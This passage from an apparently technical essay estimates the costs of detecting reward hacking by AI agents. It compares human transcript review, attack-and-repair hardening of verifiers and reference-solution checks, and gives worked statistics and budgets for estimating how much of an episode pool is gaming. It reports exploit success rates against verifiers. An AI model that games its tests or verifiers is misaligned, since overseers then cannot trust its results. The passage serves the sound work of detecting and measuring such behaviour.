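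These engineers were judging tasks, and reading an agent's transcript may take more or less time. METR doesn't publish the hours or pay behind MALT. At 10 to 30 minutes each, reviewing MALT's 2,690 reviewed transcripts would have taken 450 to 1,350 hours, or $45,000 to $135,000 at $100 an hour. METR estimates that it can review only about 5% of runs during an evaluation, and reviewers have to divide their time between alarms and anchors.

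Automated checks are far cheaper. The table lists model-call costs from Rajan and from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, which describes the attack-and-repair loop.

| Work | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and comparisons with the reference, SWE-bench Verified | $14.36 | $0.29 per task |
| Comparisons with the reference, SWE-agent-LM's training data | $45.88 | $0.05 per patch |
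| Comparisons with the reference, R2E-Gym | $26.75 | $0.06 per patch |
| Audit of Open-SWE-Traces, an Nvidia dataset | $2.51 | $0.01 per episode |
| Attack and repair, Terminal Bench | $152.59 | $1.45 per task |
| Attack and repair, SETA | $255.66 | $1.65 per task |
| Attack and repair, KernelBench | $234.49 | $4.42 per task |

The comparisons with a reference solution are cheap even when the cost of checking patches that didn't match is included. In SWE-agent-LM's data, they cost 6.5 cents for each of the 704 patches that matched the reference on every case in the bug report, and 13 cents for each of the 343 that matched it on every tested input.

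None of these sums is the full cost. The attack-and-repair figures exclude the preparation, the computers and some of the judging and review calls. Rajan's comparisons needed a few hours of computing time, as well as tasks that already had reference solutions.

Cheaper versions of the loop gave weaker protection. A single round of repair, based on attacks collected beforehand, cost $0.24 per Terminal Bench task. Claude Opus 5 then succeeded in at least 72.5% of attacks when given the verifier's source code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Omitting the checks that protect legitimate solutions did not reduce the cost, which was $2.08 per task without them.

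### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A cheap check can remove most gaming episodes before anyone reads the transcripts. Suppose 850 of 1,000 passing episodes are gaming, and a comparison with the reference rejects 90% of those and 5% of the clean ones. About 228 episodes remain, and 63% of them are clean. To get 59 anchors, the team runs about 414 comparisons for roughly $22 and reads 95 transcripts for $4,750. Without the check, it would have to read 393 transcripts for $19,650.

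The first check would also lower the share of gamed episodes among the anchors. If the reader misses 10% of gamed episodes and the two checks make independent mistakes, about 6% of the episodes the reader approves would be gamed, compared with 36% without the first check.

The quick check must use different evidence from the detector, or it will discard the clean episodes that the detector tends to flag.

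The audit by Yao and colleagues is cheaper because it reuses tests across attempts at the same task. An anchor set should draw its episodes from different tasks, so reusing tests saves money mainly when a team has to reject several attempts at a task before finding a clean one.

### Estimating how much of a pool is gaming

Before paying for hundreds of readings, a team needs to know the yield. Prediction-powered inference estimates it from a model judge's verdict on every episode and people's verdicts on a random few. The estimate is

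(share the judge flags in the whole pool) + (average of person's verdict − judge's verdict in the sample),

where a verdict is 1 for gaming and 0 for clean. The second term corrects the judge's bias. For example, suppose a judge flags 22% of 10,000 episodes. People read 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly flagged eight and missed four. The correction is (4 − 8)/200, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 20%.

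Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

σ<sub>*f*</sub>²/*N* + σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*n*,

where *N* is the number of episodes the judge scores and *n* the number people read. The variance of the judge's verdicts, σ<sub>*f*</sub>², hardly matters when *N* is large. The important quantity is σ<sub>ε</sub>², the variance of the difference between the person and the judge.

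If a fifth of the pool is gaming, people's verdicts alone have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the judge errs on 6% of episodes, the difference between its verdict and a person's is 1 or −1 on those episodes and zero otherwise, so the difference has a variance of about 0.06. With the judge, 200 human readings give the estimated gaming rate a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, instead of 5.5. Without the judge, that precision would take about 500 readings.

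The advantage disappears when gaming is rare. In a pool with 6% gaming, people's verdicts have a variance of only 0.056, so the same judge makes the estimate slightly worse. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a well-chosen weight guarantees that the judge doesn't make the estimate worse, and the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). Chen and colleagues show that the best weight reduces the number of readings by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's. If the judge's errors are split evenly between misses and false accusations, the reduction is 66% when a fifth of the pool is gaming, but only 22% when 6% is.

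*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler design, which uses the judge's scores to organise an ordinary human sample, and adding corrections only if they justify their full cost. In the example where a fifth of episodes involve gaming, sampling flagged and unflagged episodes in proportion to their numbers gives a variance of 0.054, the same as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

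Teams that want to check the estimate after every reading need a different kind of interval, which requires more labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested one on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation. With three inexpensive judges, it needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed 742. A random sample of about 380 headlines would give the same width without any judge if the team fixed the sample size in advance and checked the estimate only once.

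These methods estimate the purity of a pool without certifying any individual episode. When a fifth of the episodes in a pool involve gaming and the judge's errors are evenly split, nearly 4% of the episodes it passes still involve gaming. The estimate doesn't identify which ones, so someone still has to check each anchor.

### The three sources compared

| | Hardened environments | Transcripts read by people | Outcomes checked again |
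|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | About $1.50 to $4.50 per task in model calls, plus engineers' time | Low: written rules and training for readers | Low if reference solutions exist, high if someone must write them |
| Cost per episode checked | About $3 to run the agent | $17 to $200 | About 5 cents for a comparison with the reference, far more for experts |
| Standard reached | No known exploit succeeded | No attempt that the reader could see | Correct outcome on the inputs tested |
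| Refreshing | Easy to run again, but the current model must attack the environments first | Full price each time, and more as gaming spreads | Easy for tasks that already have a reference |

The $3 is roughly what Dan and colleagues spent per task to run agents on SWE-bench Pro V2. Episodes from the training log cost nothing extra. Formal proof would belong in the last column, but writing a specification takes too much effort for most tasks.

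Only reading addresses the no-attempt standard directly. The other two sources are most useful for raising the yield of what people read.

### Two ways to spend $20,000

Suppose a team has $20,000, a transcript takes 30 minutes to read, and attack and repair costs $1.50 per task. In the first scenario, training has just begun and 6% of episodes contain an exploit attempt. In the second, training is well advanced and 80% do. The second scenario uses the earlier success rates for hardened environments, 12.1% for exploits and 91.2% for honest work.

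| | Gaming rare | Gaming common |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers prepare environments | $2,000 (20 hours) | $5,000 (50 hours) |
| Attack and repair | $450 (300 tasks) | $1,050 (700 tasks) |
| Run the current model | $820 (273 episodes) | $2,100 (700 episodes) |
| Read episodes for the first set | $6,600 (124 anchors) | $9,750 (127 anchors) |
| Read fresh episodes later in training | $7,050 (132 anchors) | none |
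| Have another person re-check some anchors | $2,950 (59 anchors) | $2,100 (42 anchors) |
| Total | $19,870 | $20,000 |

When gaming is rare, reading episodes is efficient, so the team spends most of its money on that. It can afford a good first set and enough fresh anchors to test once whether the false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 5%.

When gaming is common, the team should spend part of the budget on the environments first, then read only the rewarded episodes. About 195 of the 700 earn full reward, and 65% of those are clean. Without the work on the environments, the whole budget would yield about 59 anchors from passing episodes, 85% of which are gaming, and nothing would be left for re-checking.

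The second plan's anchors are all successes, which leaves it without honest failures. Only about 2.4% of the unrewarded episodes are honest failures, so finding one takes about 41 readings and costs about $2,000. A team that expects to need them should collect them early.

The $5,000 for engineers is the least certain figure. If the environments needed as much work as SWE-bench Pro did, preparation alone would cost about $40,000. Each later set of 59 anchors would then cost about $6,000 instead of $19,650, so the team would recover the $40,000 after three later sets, provided the repairs kept working as the model improved.
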